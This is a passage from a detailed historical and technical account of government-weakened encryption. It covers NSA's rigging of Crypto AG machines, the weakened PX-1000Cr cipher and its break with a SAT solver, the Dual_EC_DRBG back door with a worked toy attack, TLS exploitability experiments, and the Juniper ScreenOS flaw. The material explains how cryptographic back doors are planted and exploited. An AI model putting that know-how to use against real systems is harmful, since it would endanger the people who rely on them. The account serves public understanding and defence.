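By mid-1979 Frasier had died and Jenks had left, so NSA had lost its two most important designers of such ciphers. The partners replaced them with Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor who became the company's mathematician. Widman saw that the 1979 repair would not hold for long. He told customers that the algorithm had weaknesses, that it predated him and that he would fix it. The new algorithm of 1981 withstood even an advanced known-plaintext attack and appeared secure to outsiders, but the owners could exploit it just as well as the old one.

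Each repair fixed the flaw the customer had reported, so the machine would have passed if the customer had repeated the test. A state that finds a fault in a hardware security module would be in a similar position if only the maker can write and sign new firmware. The state could confirm that the old fault was gone, but it would have to examine all of the new firmware to know what else had changed.

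### The engineers who made machines stronger

Most Crypto AG staff did not know who they were working for. NSA officials who visited Zug in August 1970 noticed that the engineers would improve a machine for almost any customer who asked, and realised that this would be hard to control.

Keeping the machines readable remained difficult. In the autumn of 1978 Egypt complained about the T-450, a teleprinter version of the H-460. Frasier prepared a repair that would let NSA keep reading the messages, but Spörndli had already written one that would not. NSA's version went to Egypt, but only after the dispute had caused a crisis inside the company. That November, Yugoslav officials in Belgrade showed two Crypto AG employees how to break another device, the MCC-314, whose weakness came from the German cipher office. Two NSA experts flew to Frankfurt in December with a suitable repair, but learned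 that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in 1978, caused similar trouble. She broke the HC-500 algorithm even after NSA had repaired it, and she designed a data encryptor, the HC-740, that NSA could not read. NSA quickly made a chip to weaken the HC-740, but it came too late for the first 50 units. The agency allowed those to be sold unweakened because the buyers would be banks.

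Frutiger no longer worked at Crypto AG by then. According to Crypto Museum, Wagner dismissed him on 10 March 1977 over the Syrian repair, against the wishes of NSA and the CIA, which thought an angry former employee would be dangerous. The agencies tried to find him other work without his knowledge. Frutiger told the Swiss newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* in February 2020 that he had known about the operation and cooperated with it, and that he had left because his conscience no longer let him rig machines. The minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola support his claim that he knew and cooperated, since they show he was in the room with NSA and CIA staff, but they don't show whether he resigned or was dismissed.

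Managers repeatedly told engineers to replace a good algorithm with one from outside, and in most cases the engineers could see that the substitute was weaker. They could suspect a foreign service, but a company may have ordinary reasons for preferring a consultant's design, and the weakness alone did not show who was behind it. Widman's arrival made the managers' position easier because the engineers were more inclined to accept a respected academic's reasons. He reworked their strong algorithms so that eavesdroppers could read the encrypted messages. Explaining these changes to the engineers was still the most demanding part of his job.

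Frutiger eventually filed a secret complaint with the Swiss authorities about rigged equipment. His complaint and Bühler's accusations led to the police inquiries of the 1990s. The police examined machines and found no evidence. If they were looking for a hidden transmitter or an unexplained component, they would probably have missed the faults, which by then were in the mathematics of the encryption.

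### Where else could they buy?

After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that its codes had been broken and called Widman to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the enemy had listened to the navy's voice scramblers, which were analogue and notoriously insecure, but he bluffed that nobody had broken the digital HC-500 machines. His account of the scramblers was true but incomplete. He did not mention that one of the two was Crypto AG's own and that, as Crypto Museum records, the German cipher office had made it readable. After a long argument, the Argentines accepted his explanation and kept buying.

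Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, an American competitor. Widman answered that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could be confident of this because NSA helped approve those licences. He also promised Chile a stronger algorithm of its own, and Chile stayed. Egypt complained for years, but when Widman questioned its experts, they criticised features unrelated to security, and he concluded that they were guessing. Egypt finally moved to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company. According to the leaked documents, the BND controlled Mils too, but most of the company's equipment used one-time tapes, and it is unclear how much of that equipment the BND could have weakened.

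At its height, Crypto AG was the preferred supplier to 80% to 90% of the world market. The documents list 14 other makers as under Western control, including Siemens, Philips, Motorola, Datotek and Rohde & Schwarz. The degree of control varied. Western services visited new companies and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for products whose encrypted traffic they could read. In at least one small German firm, the BND also placed an engineer who wrote the algorithms. A customer that bought from two of these makers to avoid depending on one would have gained very little.

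Gretag, the Swiss competitor, refused to cooperate. When Libya bought its equipment and other governments threatened to follow, Crypto AG offered lower prices, and a smear campaign damaged Gretag's reputation. AT&T bought Gretag in 1991 under pressure from the CIA. The CIA hoped to control the encryption used for international bank transfers, but Gretag had just sold that part of the business to a new Swiss firm called Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned Omnisec as well.

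How well all this worked shows in NSA's results for about 1980, after customers had complained about at least five of the company's devices.

| Source of the intercepted messages | Share NSA could read, about 1980 |
| --- | --- |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines that the two services had influenced | 96% |
| New Gretag machines | 7% |

The CX-52 was a strong machine, but NSA could read its messages when users set it badly or had bought the altered model, and so it read half the traffic. When NSA designed the electronic ciphers itself, it could read nearly all the traffic, despite the repairs. NSA estimated that without Crypto AG it would have read only about half as much in 1977. That estimate is harder to check than the other figures because it is about something that didn't happen.

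Crypto AG did lose some customers. Iraq insisted on producing its own equipment, and the company lost most of its sales there. By the late 1980s, universities were teaching and debating cryptography, and NSA found it harder to design weak algorithms that would survive academic scrutiny.

### The PX-1000Cr, a weakened cipher in public view

Secrecy about the Crypto AG algorithms makes it hard to judge how well their weaknesses were hidden. The PX-1000, a Dutch pocket message terminal, is easier to study because outsiders have its complete software from before and after NSA changed it. The Amsterdam firm Text Lite developed the device, and Philips began selling it in 1983. Users typed a message, encrypted it and sent it over a telephone line. The encryption was DES, the American government's public standard, which had a 56-bit key and was then considered strong by cryptographers.

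NSA persuaded Philips to withdraw the device. Crypto Museum's *PX-1000Cr algorithm* reports that the Americans bought the entire stock of 12,000 for 16.6 million guilders, or nearly 1,400 guilders each. By 1984 a new version, the PX-1000Cr, was on sale with an NSA-supplied algorithm that was supposedly at least as good as DES.

At least one group of users seems to have avoided the weakened version. Dutch supporters of the African National Congress wanted a secure way to communicate with Nelson Mandela in prison. According to the activist Conny Braam, one of her colleagues met a man in an Amsterdam pub who was said to have developed the device. The man said the original was no longer sold because its encryption was too strong, and he later found them a few of the original devices.

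In 2014 Crypto Museum published the contents of both versions' memory chips. The same year, Brücker showed in *Government intervention on consumer crypto hardware* that the original implemented DES correctly and that the replacement was a different kind of cipher, but did not establish how strong the replacement was. The museum's team described the new algorithm in 2016 and thought it clearly weaker than DES, although nobody had broken it.

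The cipher looks respectable in outline. The user enters 16 characters, and the device keeps four bits of each to form a 64-bit key, eight bits longer than a DES key. Four shift registers, with 27, 29, 31 and 32 cells, generate bits. The device mixes these bits with the key and the last four encrypted characters, then uses a table to convert each group of six bits into one. Eight of the resulting bits form a byte that encrypts the next character.

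The device fills the registers by writing each four-bit piece of the key next to a copy with its bits inverted, so that 0110 becomes 10010110. It adds nothing random, which leaves a rigid pattern in the starting state. Text characters use only seven of the eight bits in a byte, and because the eighth is always zero, every encrypted character reveals one bit of the cipher's output. The first character of each message is also fixed, so an attacker knows it in advance.

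In *NSA's Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr*, the programmer Stefan Marsiske explains how he broke the cipher by turning it into equations. Each step of a shift register is already a set of sums. He rewrote the tables as polynomials, in which every output bit is a sum of products of input bits. He had trouble recognising the four registers in the code, so he used a program-analysis tool to list which bits affected which. He then gave all the equations and 17 characters of encrypted text to Z3, a free Microsoft program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Z3 returns the key and the message, or reports that no key fits. With fewer than 17 characters, it finds several possible keys, and the number doubles with each missing character.

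His first correct solution took 50 seconds. After he prepared more of the equations in advance, it took less than four seconds on one thread of a laptop's processor. Crypto Museum's *NSA algorithm broken by Stef* (2022) confirms the result from a demonstration. The break took him several months of intermittent work, using only the laptop and free tools. It came eight years after the museum released the software, which suggests that a customer could have had the full design of such a cipher without knowing it was weak.

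Marsiske concludes that the algorithm is a back door, because the same method falls far short of breaking DES. It is difficult to believe that the weakness was an honest mistake or a compromise to suit a small processor, since the original PX-1000 ran DES and NSA paid to get that version off the market. The Z3 solver did not exist in the 1980s, and nobody outside NSA knows what method the agency used then.

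An owner comparing software versions might miss the weaknesses in another Philips device, the UA-8295, in which NSA also replaced DES. A researcher writing as stf (2024) compared the two versions' code in *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* and found that the new algorithm takes a key of about 80 bits but immediately reduces it to 56. It also starts each message from one of only 4,096 values, so among the first 80 messages sent with the same key, two are likely to share a starting value. Nobody has published a fast attack like the one on the PX-1000Cr. Trying four of the key's seven bytes took stf 70 minutes and left 16 million possible messages.

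The altered software also includes a small change to what appears to be the routine that computes its checksum, a short number owners use to confirm that software is unmodified. With that change, a device running the altered software reports the same checksum as one running the original. To detect the substitution, an owner would have had to read the software out of the chip and compare it directly with the original.

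## Dual_EC_DRBG: a random number generator with a secret key

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator whose main weakness is useful only to someone who knows a particular secret number. By contrast, anyone with good enough mathematicians could break some of Crypto AG's ciphers, and other governments did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the American civilian government, published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. NSA had supplied the algorithm and two constants it depends on, and whoever chose the constants could have kept the secret number. Researchers raised the problem before publication and again, much more publicly, in 2007, but companies still sold certified products containing the generator until 2013.

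### How the generator works

The program in a random number generator stretches a little true randomness into as many bits as the device needs. It keeps a secret number called its state. For each request, it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. The device uses some outputs as secret keys and sends others over the network unencrypted, as values that only need to be different each time. Anyone who learns the state can run the same program and compute every later output, so an eavesdropper must not be able to work out the state from an output.

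Dual_EC, short for "dual elliptic curve", does this with points on an elliptic curve. The curve is a set of points (x, y) with whole-number coordinates that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime. Adding any two points by a simple rule gives a third, and adding a point Q to itself repeatedly gives its multiples 2Q, 3Q and so on. A computer can calculate sQ almost instantly even when s is a 256-bit number. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from Q and sQ on a well-chosen curve of that size. Points also come in mirror-image pairs, (x, y) and (x, −y), and multiplying both points by the same number gives another mirror-image pair.

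The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If s<sub>i</sub> is the current state, and x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point, then

- the output is r<sub>i</sub> = x(s<sub>i</sub>Q)
- the next state is s<sub>i+1</sub> = x(s<sub>i</sub>P).

On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, these numbers have 256 bits. The generator drops the first 16 bits of each output and releases the other 240, or 30 bytes.

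### Turning an output into the next state

On these curves every point is a multiple of Q, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. If someone picks both points at random, nobody will know d. But a designer can choose d first and calculate P from it. That designer can take the point behind an output, s<sub>i</sub>Q, and multiply it by d:

d(s<sub>i</sub>Q) = s<sub>i</sub>(dQ) = s<sub>i</sub>P

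The x-coordinate of s<sub>i</sub>P is the next state, so the attacker can predict all later outputs from one output without finding s<sub>i</sub>.

A curve small enough to work by hand is y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. It has 18 points and a zero element, which together form a group of order 19, so 19Q is zero and the multiples then start again. With Q = (5, 1), the multiples are:

| n | nQ | Its mirror image, (19 − n)Q |
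| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 1) | (5, 16) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (6, 14) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | (10, 11) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 16) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | (9, 1) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | (16, 4) |
| 7 | (0, 6) | (0, 11) |
| 8 | (13, 7) | (13, 10) |
| 9 | (7, 6) | (7, 11) |

Suppose the designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6). A user's device is in state 7. It outputs the x-coordinate of 7Q = (0, 6), which is 0. To get its next state, it computes 7P = 21Q, which equals 2Q after subtracting 19 from 21. Since 2Q = (6, 3), the next state is 6.

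The attacker sees only the output, 0. Putting x = 0 into the curve equation gives y² = 2, and modulo 17 the solutions are 6 and 11, so the point behind the output was (0, 6) or (0, 11). Three times (0, 6) is (6, 3), and three times (0, 11) is (6, 14). Both have x-coordinate 6, so the attacker knows the next state is 6, whichever point was used. The next output must be the x-coordinate of 6Q, which is 16. The attacker can then calculate the following state, 5, and its output, 9, in the same way.

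Anyone could find d on this curve by trying 18 values, but on P-256 the best published methods take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far too many to carry out.

The 16 missing bits hardly slow down an attacker who knows d. They can take 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, values, and the attacker tries each one. About half of the resulting x-coordinates belong to no point on the curve, which leaves around 32,768 candidates. For each candidate, the attacker computes the next state and the output it would produce, then compares that output with the device's actual next output. Even two bytes of the next output are enough to eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates.

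In a key ceremony, a hardware security module might send a 32-byte random challenge to a smart card and then draw the shared key from the same generator. Anyone who recorded the challenge and knew d could compute the key, along with the random numbers the module uses to divide it into shares. Generating keys until one repeats would expose a generator with 40 bits of entropy, but not this one, because its state has 256 bits. The attack only works forwards, so it cannot recover a key made before the first public output. It also needs a long enough piece of output. If a device published only 12 bytes from each block, the attacker would have to guess the other 160 bits, which is too many to search.

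### NSA's points and the American text at ISO

Dual_EC began in X9, a committee that writes standards for American banks. X9 started work on random number generators in 1998 and made little progress until 2003, when staff from NIST and NSA took over most of the writing. NIST prepared its own version in parallel. According to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review that followed the scandal, NSA contributed Dual_EC and one other generator, and NIST concentrated on designs closer to its expertise.

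NIST's staff knew little about elliptic curves. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the fullest history of the affair, quotes a note that the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey left in an internal draft. Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the section. The standard named Kelsey and a colleague as its authors, and Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen know of no document published at the time that identified NSA as the source of Dual_EC.

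The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing its own standard, which did not include Dual_EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on its 2003 draft, 19 approved it, and most of the comments concerned small corrections. The United States objected that the whole document lacked depth and attached a 153-page replacement, based on the unfinished X9 text, that included Dual_EC with the same P and Q. ISO adopted the American approach, and its 2005 standard contained the generator. Voting did not protect the other countries, because the United States had done most of the technical work and they accepted its text.

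On 27 October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson answered that P was the curve's usual base point and Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a number e and the public key is the point eP. Anyone who has e can easily calculate d, because the two are inverses. In the small example, Q = 13P, so e is 13 and d is 3, because 13 × 3 = 39 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. Johnson had described how somebody could have come to hold the secret number, but apparently neither man realised what that meant.

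He also mentioned that Q could be generated more safely, in the same way as a standard base point, so that nobody would know e. But he wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood the significance of this at the time. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for forbidding Johnson to discuss the alternative, although the email does not prove that NSA kept e.

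### Certification required the suspect constants

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005. They applied for a patent on both using the back door and avoiding it. The American patent office sent the application to the Defense Department that spring to check whether it should be secret, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that NSA knew of the back door by April 2005 at the latest. The department did not ask for secrecy. The full application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, and attracted almost no attention until December 2013. Brown later said he had expected publicity about the problem to make NIST and X9 drop the default points.

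Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft researcher, reported the same attack to the X9 group in 2005. NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices already using those points to be eligible for certification, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, recalls that the danger did not seem real to the group and that at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but did not take the obvious step of replacing the originals with points chosen in a way anyone could check.

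The appendix advised against making one's own points, and another paragraph made it impractical. *The basic back door* quotes the text as requiring applications that needed FIPS 140-2 certification to use one of the approved curves "with associated points". FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic products, and federal agencies need products certified under it. The rule was already in the June 2004 draft, so NIST did not write it in response to the warnings, but nobody changed it when the option was added. As far as Kelsey knows, no one ever used the option. A foreign government that insisted on an American certificate, as a careful buyer might, would have excluded every product that used Dual_EC with its maker's own points.

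NIST also ignored a separate fault. Because the generator discards only 16 bits, the number of valid points that produce each possible output varies slightly around 32,768, so some outputs are a little more likely than others. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported this bias in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The bias has little practical effect, but a generator that fails statistical tests would not normally get into a standard. Discarding many more bits would have removed the bias and closed the back door, because each extra discarded bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker must make. NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST published the standard in June with the bias intact.

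NIST changed the algorithm in March 2007, this time to the attacker's benefit. Users could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version this often defeated the attack, even if the attacker could guess the data. The attacker could still compute s<sub>i</sub>P, but the device altered s<sub>i</sub> before multiplying, and the attacker had no simple way to correct for that. The 2007 version updated the state once more at the end of each request, before the extra data came in, and the attack worked again. NIST's stated purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* describes a simpler change that would have done this more efficiently without restoring the back door. It raises the suspicion that NSA asked for the update, but leaves open whether the effect was deliberate.

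### From public warning to withdrawal

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow explained the attack in a short talk at Crypto, the main annual conference on cryptography. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Schneier (2007) brought the warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised against using the generator at all. NIST wrote back to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual_EC in the standard.

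More than 50 certified products included Dual_EC, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it. It was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives even with every known shortcut, its output was biased, and a well-known critic had told everyone to avoid it. The American security company RSA had even made it the default generator in BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set Dual_EC as the default.

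RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the company's market had narrowed mainly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual_EC the default helped it meet certification requirements. That may explain why RSA offered Dual_EC, but it is a weak reason for making it the default, because NIST had approved three other, much faster generators in the same standard.

The *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on 5 September 2013 on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a $250 million-a-year programme whose work included influencing standards and inserting vulnerabilities into commercial products. According to the *Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC, and the NSA privately called the effort to get the generator through the international body "a challenge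 in finesse".

NIST advised against the generator within days, but formally removing it took longer. *Dual EC DRBG* reports that a draft standard without the generator appeared in April 2014 and the final version in June 2015. The withdrawal came almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk and followed a leak rather than new mathematics.

Nobody outside NSA has produced the secret number, and NSA has not admitted having it. The points would look the same if the designer had deleted e, so examining them cannot show whether NSA has it. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who examined the records for NIST's review, thought it highly likely that NSA had created a back door. He also found that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. The blocked alternative, the reported payment and the leaked memos together strongly support his conclusion about the back door.

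### The TLS experiment of 2014

Shumow and Ferguson's attack needs about 32 bytes of consecutive output, which real products may not reveal. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the attack would work against TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. At the start of a connection, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, and often a 32-byte session number as well. It also generates a secret from which the two sides derive their encryption keys. If the server generates all of these with Dual_EC, an eavesdropper may be able to compute the generator's state from the public bytes and run it forward to obtain the secret.

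The researchers did not know d for the official points, so they generated their own points with a known d and substituted them in four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and OpenSSL. For the first three, they had to reverse-engineer the compiled code to find the constants and the self-tests that depended on them. They then attacked connections using a cluster of 16 processors.

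| Library | Consecutive bytes available | Longest time to recover the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSAFE-C | 31 to 60 | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE-Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with data from earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with data from one connection | about 30 | 183 minutes |

The differences come from how each library used the generator's output, not from the curve. BSAFE-C drew the session number and the 28-byte value from one continuous run of output, so the attack took less than three seconds. BSAFE-Java revealed only the 28 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16. SChannel altered the first four bytes of its session number before sending it, and an attacker who had to rely on that number needed up to three hours.

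OpenSSL's version had passed certification, although a bug stopped it from running when a user selected Dual_EC. Checkoway and colleagues fixed the bug and found that OpenSSL added the time, a counter and a process number to each request. If the attacker knew the counter and process number, the attack took about a second. Otherwise it took at least 83 minutes, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled the time.

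Apart from some of the OpenSSL cases, each of these attacks used between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar's worth of electricity. They are hard to notice because the eavesdropper sends nothing, and they can be run on recordings made years earlier. With some types of signature, a single connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

The experiment does not show how much traffic anyone read. BSAFE-Java marks its connections with a recognisable string, and a scan of the internet found that string on only 386 of 8 million servers. The researchers call the back door's exploitability "fragile", since small programming choices can make an attack require much more computation or prevent it altogether.

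Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS, would have removed much of that difficulty by making each side send more public random bytes. Margaret Salter, an NSA employee, and Eric Rescorla, an outside engineer, proposed it in 2008. The Defense Department had requested it on the grounds that the existing 28 bytes were too few for "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal did not define. Bernstein and colleagues found no security benefit, but calculated that it would reduce a typical Dual_EC attack from about 2<sup>31</sup> steps to 2<sup>15</sup>. BSAFE-Java contained code for Extended Random, but it was switched off in the version the researchers had. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal.

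### Richard George's defence

Richard George, technical director of NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, said in a May 2014 talk that NSA had wanted Dual_EC for its own use. He said he had told the standards writers that nobody else would choose it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that they could let other people use any parameters they liked. He also doubted the attack was practical. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the state "in real life", and that "No one has done it yet."

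That last statement was out of date. Aris Adamantiadis, a programmer, had published a working demonstration with his own points in December 2013. *Performance of the attacks* reports that his code recovers the state from 30 bytes of output in 12.1 seconds on a single processor. Even if this was only a laboratory exercise, Checkoway and his co-authors had released their TLS results in April 2014, a month before the talk. George was right, though, that the attack is harder in practice than the early descriptions suggested.

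His account of the parameters fits NSA's reported reply in 2005 that others could reasonably generate their own. But he leaves out the certification rule, which removed most of the practical value of doing so. It is not clear who insisted on the rule, and NSA has not publicly explained it.

The claim that NSA expected nobody else to use the generator is harder to believe. If NSA had wanted the algorithm only for its own equipment, it would not have needed to get it into an ISO standard, let alone pay a commercial supplier to make it the default, as Reuters reported it did. George's explanation also does not account for the 2004 email. Points that anyone could verify would have worked equally well in NSA's own systems, except in devices already built with the old points. Compatibility with those devices was no reason to stop Johnson from discussing the alternative.

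### Constants that anyone can check

The safer way to choose Q starts with a published number, called a seed. The designer feeds it into a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into an unpredictable number of fixed length, and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer changes the seed in a specified way and tries again. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The designer doesn't know what multiple of P the result is, because finding it would be as hard for the designer as for anyone else. Certicom's patent application described this method in 2005, and NIST's appendix required it of users who made their own points, but not of NSA.

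This would have completely solved the problem for Dual_EC, because even a designer who tried a trillion seeds would not know d for any of the resulting points.

Checkable seeds give less protection when some constants are weak in themselves and only the designer knows which. The designer can then try seeds until one produces a weak constant and publish that seed, which will pass the check. In the 1990s, NSA generated the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures from seeds whose origin it has never explained. NIST has checked that the seeds produce the curves, but it could not tell its reviewers how many seeds NSA had tried. Nobody has published a class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical, so the suspicion that NSA chose weak curves this way is not backed by any known attack.

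Requiring natural-looking seeds, such as the digits of π, does not entirely solve the problem, because a designer can still choose among many such numbers and many reasonable ways to process them. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) calculates that, under a plausible model of the rules behind the Brainpool curves, a dishonest designer could aim for a weakness that affects only one curve in a million. Partners choosing constants for a shared system could reduce this freedom by fixing the whole procedure first. Each partner would then contribute to the seed, committing to its contribution before seeing the others'.

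### NIST's procedures and the present standards

NIST's staff told the 2014 review that they had asked whether Dual_EC contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one. Felten thought that trusting NSA would have been a mistake even if NSA had been honest, because the mere possibility of a back door discouraged people from using the standard. He also rejected the idea that such a back door would help only the United States. Events supported him in 2015, when the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had changed a Dual_EC constant in its equipment. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues explain in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that this change made it possible to decrypt customers' traffic.

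The review recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be able to reject NSA's advice. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists the changes that followed. NIST would name NSA employees as authors of documents they helped write, identify any algorithm that came from NSA and require public analysis before adopting it. It would also publish and answer every comment it received. Kelsey thought these measures might help but were mostly "not enough" without more expertise and a different culture at NIST. American law still required NIST to consult NSA.

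SP 800-90A, the standard that once contained Dual_EC, is now the first of three. It specifies the programs that stretch randomness, all of which rely on hash functions or on block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size pieces. None depends on a pair of points that could hide a number like d. SP 800-90B covers the physical sources that supply the entropy, and SP 800-90C explains how to combine the programs with those sources. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced that SP 800-90C had completed the series in September 2025. NIST is also revising SP 800-90A, and its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) proposes adding a generator built from SHAKE, a newer family of hash functions. The revision was still in progress in April 2026, according to the ICMC conference session *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

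Certification now examines more of the generator, but much of the evidence still comes from the manufacturer. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the American rules with those of Germany's information security agency. In the American scheme, a laboratory sends the manufacturer test inputs for the program and checks the outputs the manufacturer returns. This confirms that the program follows the standard, but a correct implementation of Dual_EC would have passed the same kind of test. The manufacturer also supplies at least a million samples from the physical source of randomness, and the laboratory analyses them and reports to the certifiers. The German scheme also requires a mathematical model of how a physical source behaves.

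These checks help catch a manufacturer's mistakes, although laboratories have missed serious ones, including in certified Infineon chips. They are weaker against deliberate deception, because a manufacturer could submit good samples from one device and sell another. A state that relies on a partner's hardware security module could ask to take the samples itself, from modules it chooses at random from a delivery. That would catch a crude substitution, but not a well-disguised back door.

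## Juniper: a back door taken over by another attacker

Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls with its own Q instead of NSA's. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q with a different one, and Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before noticing.

NetScreen devices were firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites so that it can cross the internet safely. The devices used an operating system called ScreenOS, and their users included American government agencies.

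### Juniper's assurance of 2013

In October 2013, a month after NIST advised against Dual_EC, Juniper published a short article telling customers that ScreenOS used the generator but "should not be vulnerable". Juniper's reasons were that ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" and that it fed Dual_EC's output into a second generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers the device actually used.

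A different Q helps only if nobody knows the secret number d behind it, and Juniper has never explained how it chose the point.

The second precaution would have been enough if it had worked, because X9.31 would have hidden the raw output that the attack depends on.

### A loop that never ran

Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the code from dozens of ScreenOS versions. When the device needed random numbers, one routine set a counter to 0 and called a second routine, which took 32 bytes from Dual_EC as a new seed and key for X9.31. The first routine was then meant to run X9.31 four times, adding eight bytes to the output and 8 to the counter each time, while the counter was 31 or less.

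Both routines used the same counter, and they also stored their results in the same area of memory.

| Step | Counter | Shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First routine starts | 0 | Old data |
| Second routine calls Dual_EC | 0 | 32 raw bytes from Dual_EC |
| Second routine copies 8 bytes as the seed | 8 | The same 32 bytes |
| Second routine copies 24 bytes as the key | 32 | The same 32 bytes |
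| First routine checks whether the counter is 31 or less | 32 | The same 32 bytes, released as output |

Because the counter was already 32, the code inside the loop never ran. In the default configuration, this meant that X9.31 was skipped and the rest of ScreenOS received raw Dual_EC output.

The mistake is easy to miss because each routine looks reasonable by itself. Several experienced researchers who knew there was probably a bug in this code failed to see it until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out on Twitter. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for its FIPS certificate had missed it too, and certified the product with X9.31 as its generator.

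### What else changed in 2008

The shared counter first appeared in ScreenOS 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008. The same release introduced Dual_EC and several other changes that helped an eavesdropper who knew d.

| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of fresh seeds for X9.31 | The device's own entropy | Dual_EC |
| How often X9.31 got a new seed | Every 10,000 calls | Every call |
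| Loop counter | Private to one routine | Shared by both |
| Random value sent in each VPN handshake | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Those values generated in advance | No | Yes |

The last two changes matter because of how a VPN connection begins. Each device picks a secret number, calculates a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value to get a shared secret, from which both derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper who learns either secret number can also calculate the shared secret. The devices also exchange nonces, random values that make each connection different, usually unencrypted.

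The 32-byte nonce contained all 30 bytes of one Dual_EC output and the first two bytes of the next, which is enough for the attack. A 20-byte nonce would have left an attacker 12 of those bytes to guess, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities. Checkoway and his co-authors know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes, the length most VPN devices on the internet used.

Generating nonces in advance helped the attacker, because the attack could use one output of the generator to predict only later ones. ScreenOS prepared its public value, which required the secret number, before its nonce. If it had also generated them in that order, an eavesdropper would have needed a nonce from an earlier connection. But ScreenOS 6.2 kept stocks of both nonces and secret numbers, and always filled the nonces first. On a newly started device with one VPN configured, outputs 1 to 4 became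 nonces and outputs 5 and 6 became secret numbers. The first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so an eavesdropper could recover the generator's state from the nonce and run the generator forward to the secret number. On a busy device, the stocks could run out and the order could change, which would protect some connections.

The stock of nonces has an innocent explanation. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues measured Dual_EC at roughly 125 times slower than X9.31 in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, so it made sense to generate random numbers in advance. It is harder to explain why Juniper chose such a slow generator only to supply seeds, especially as the company never sought certification for Dual_EC. As far as outsiders know, Juniper's own engineers made all the 2008 changes.

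### The new Q

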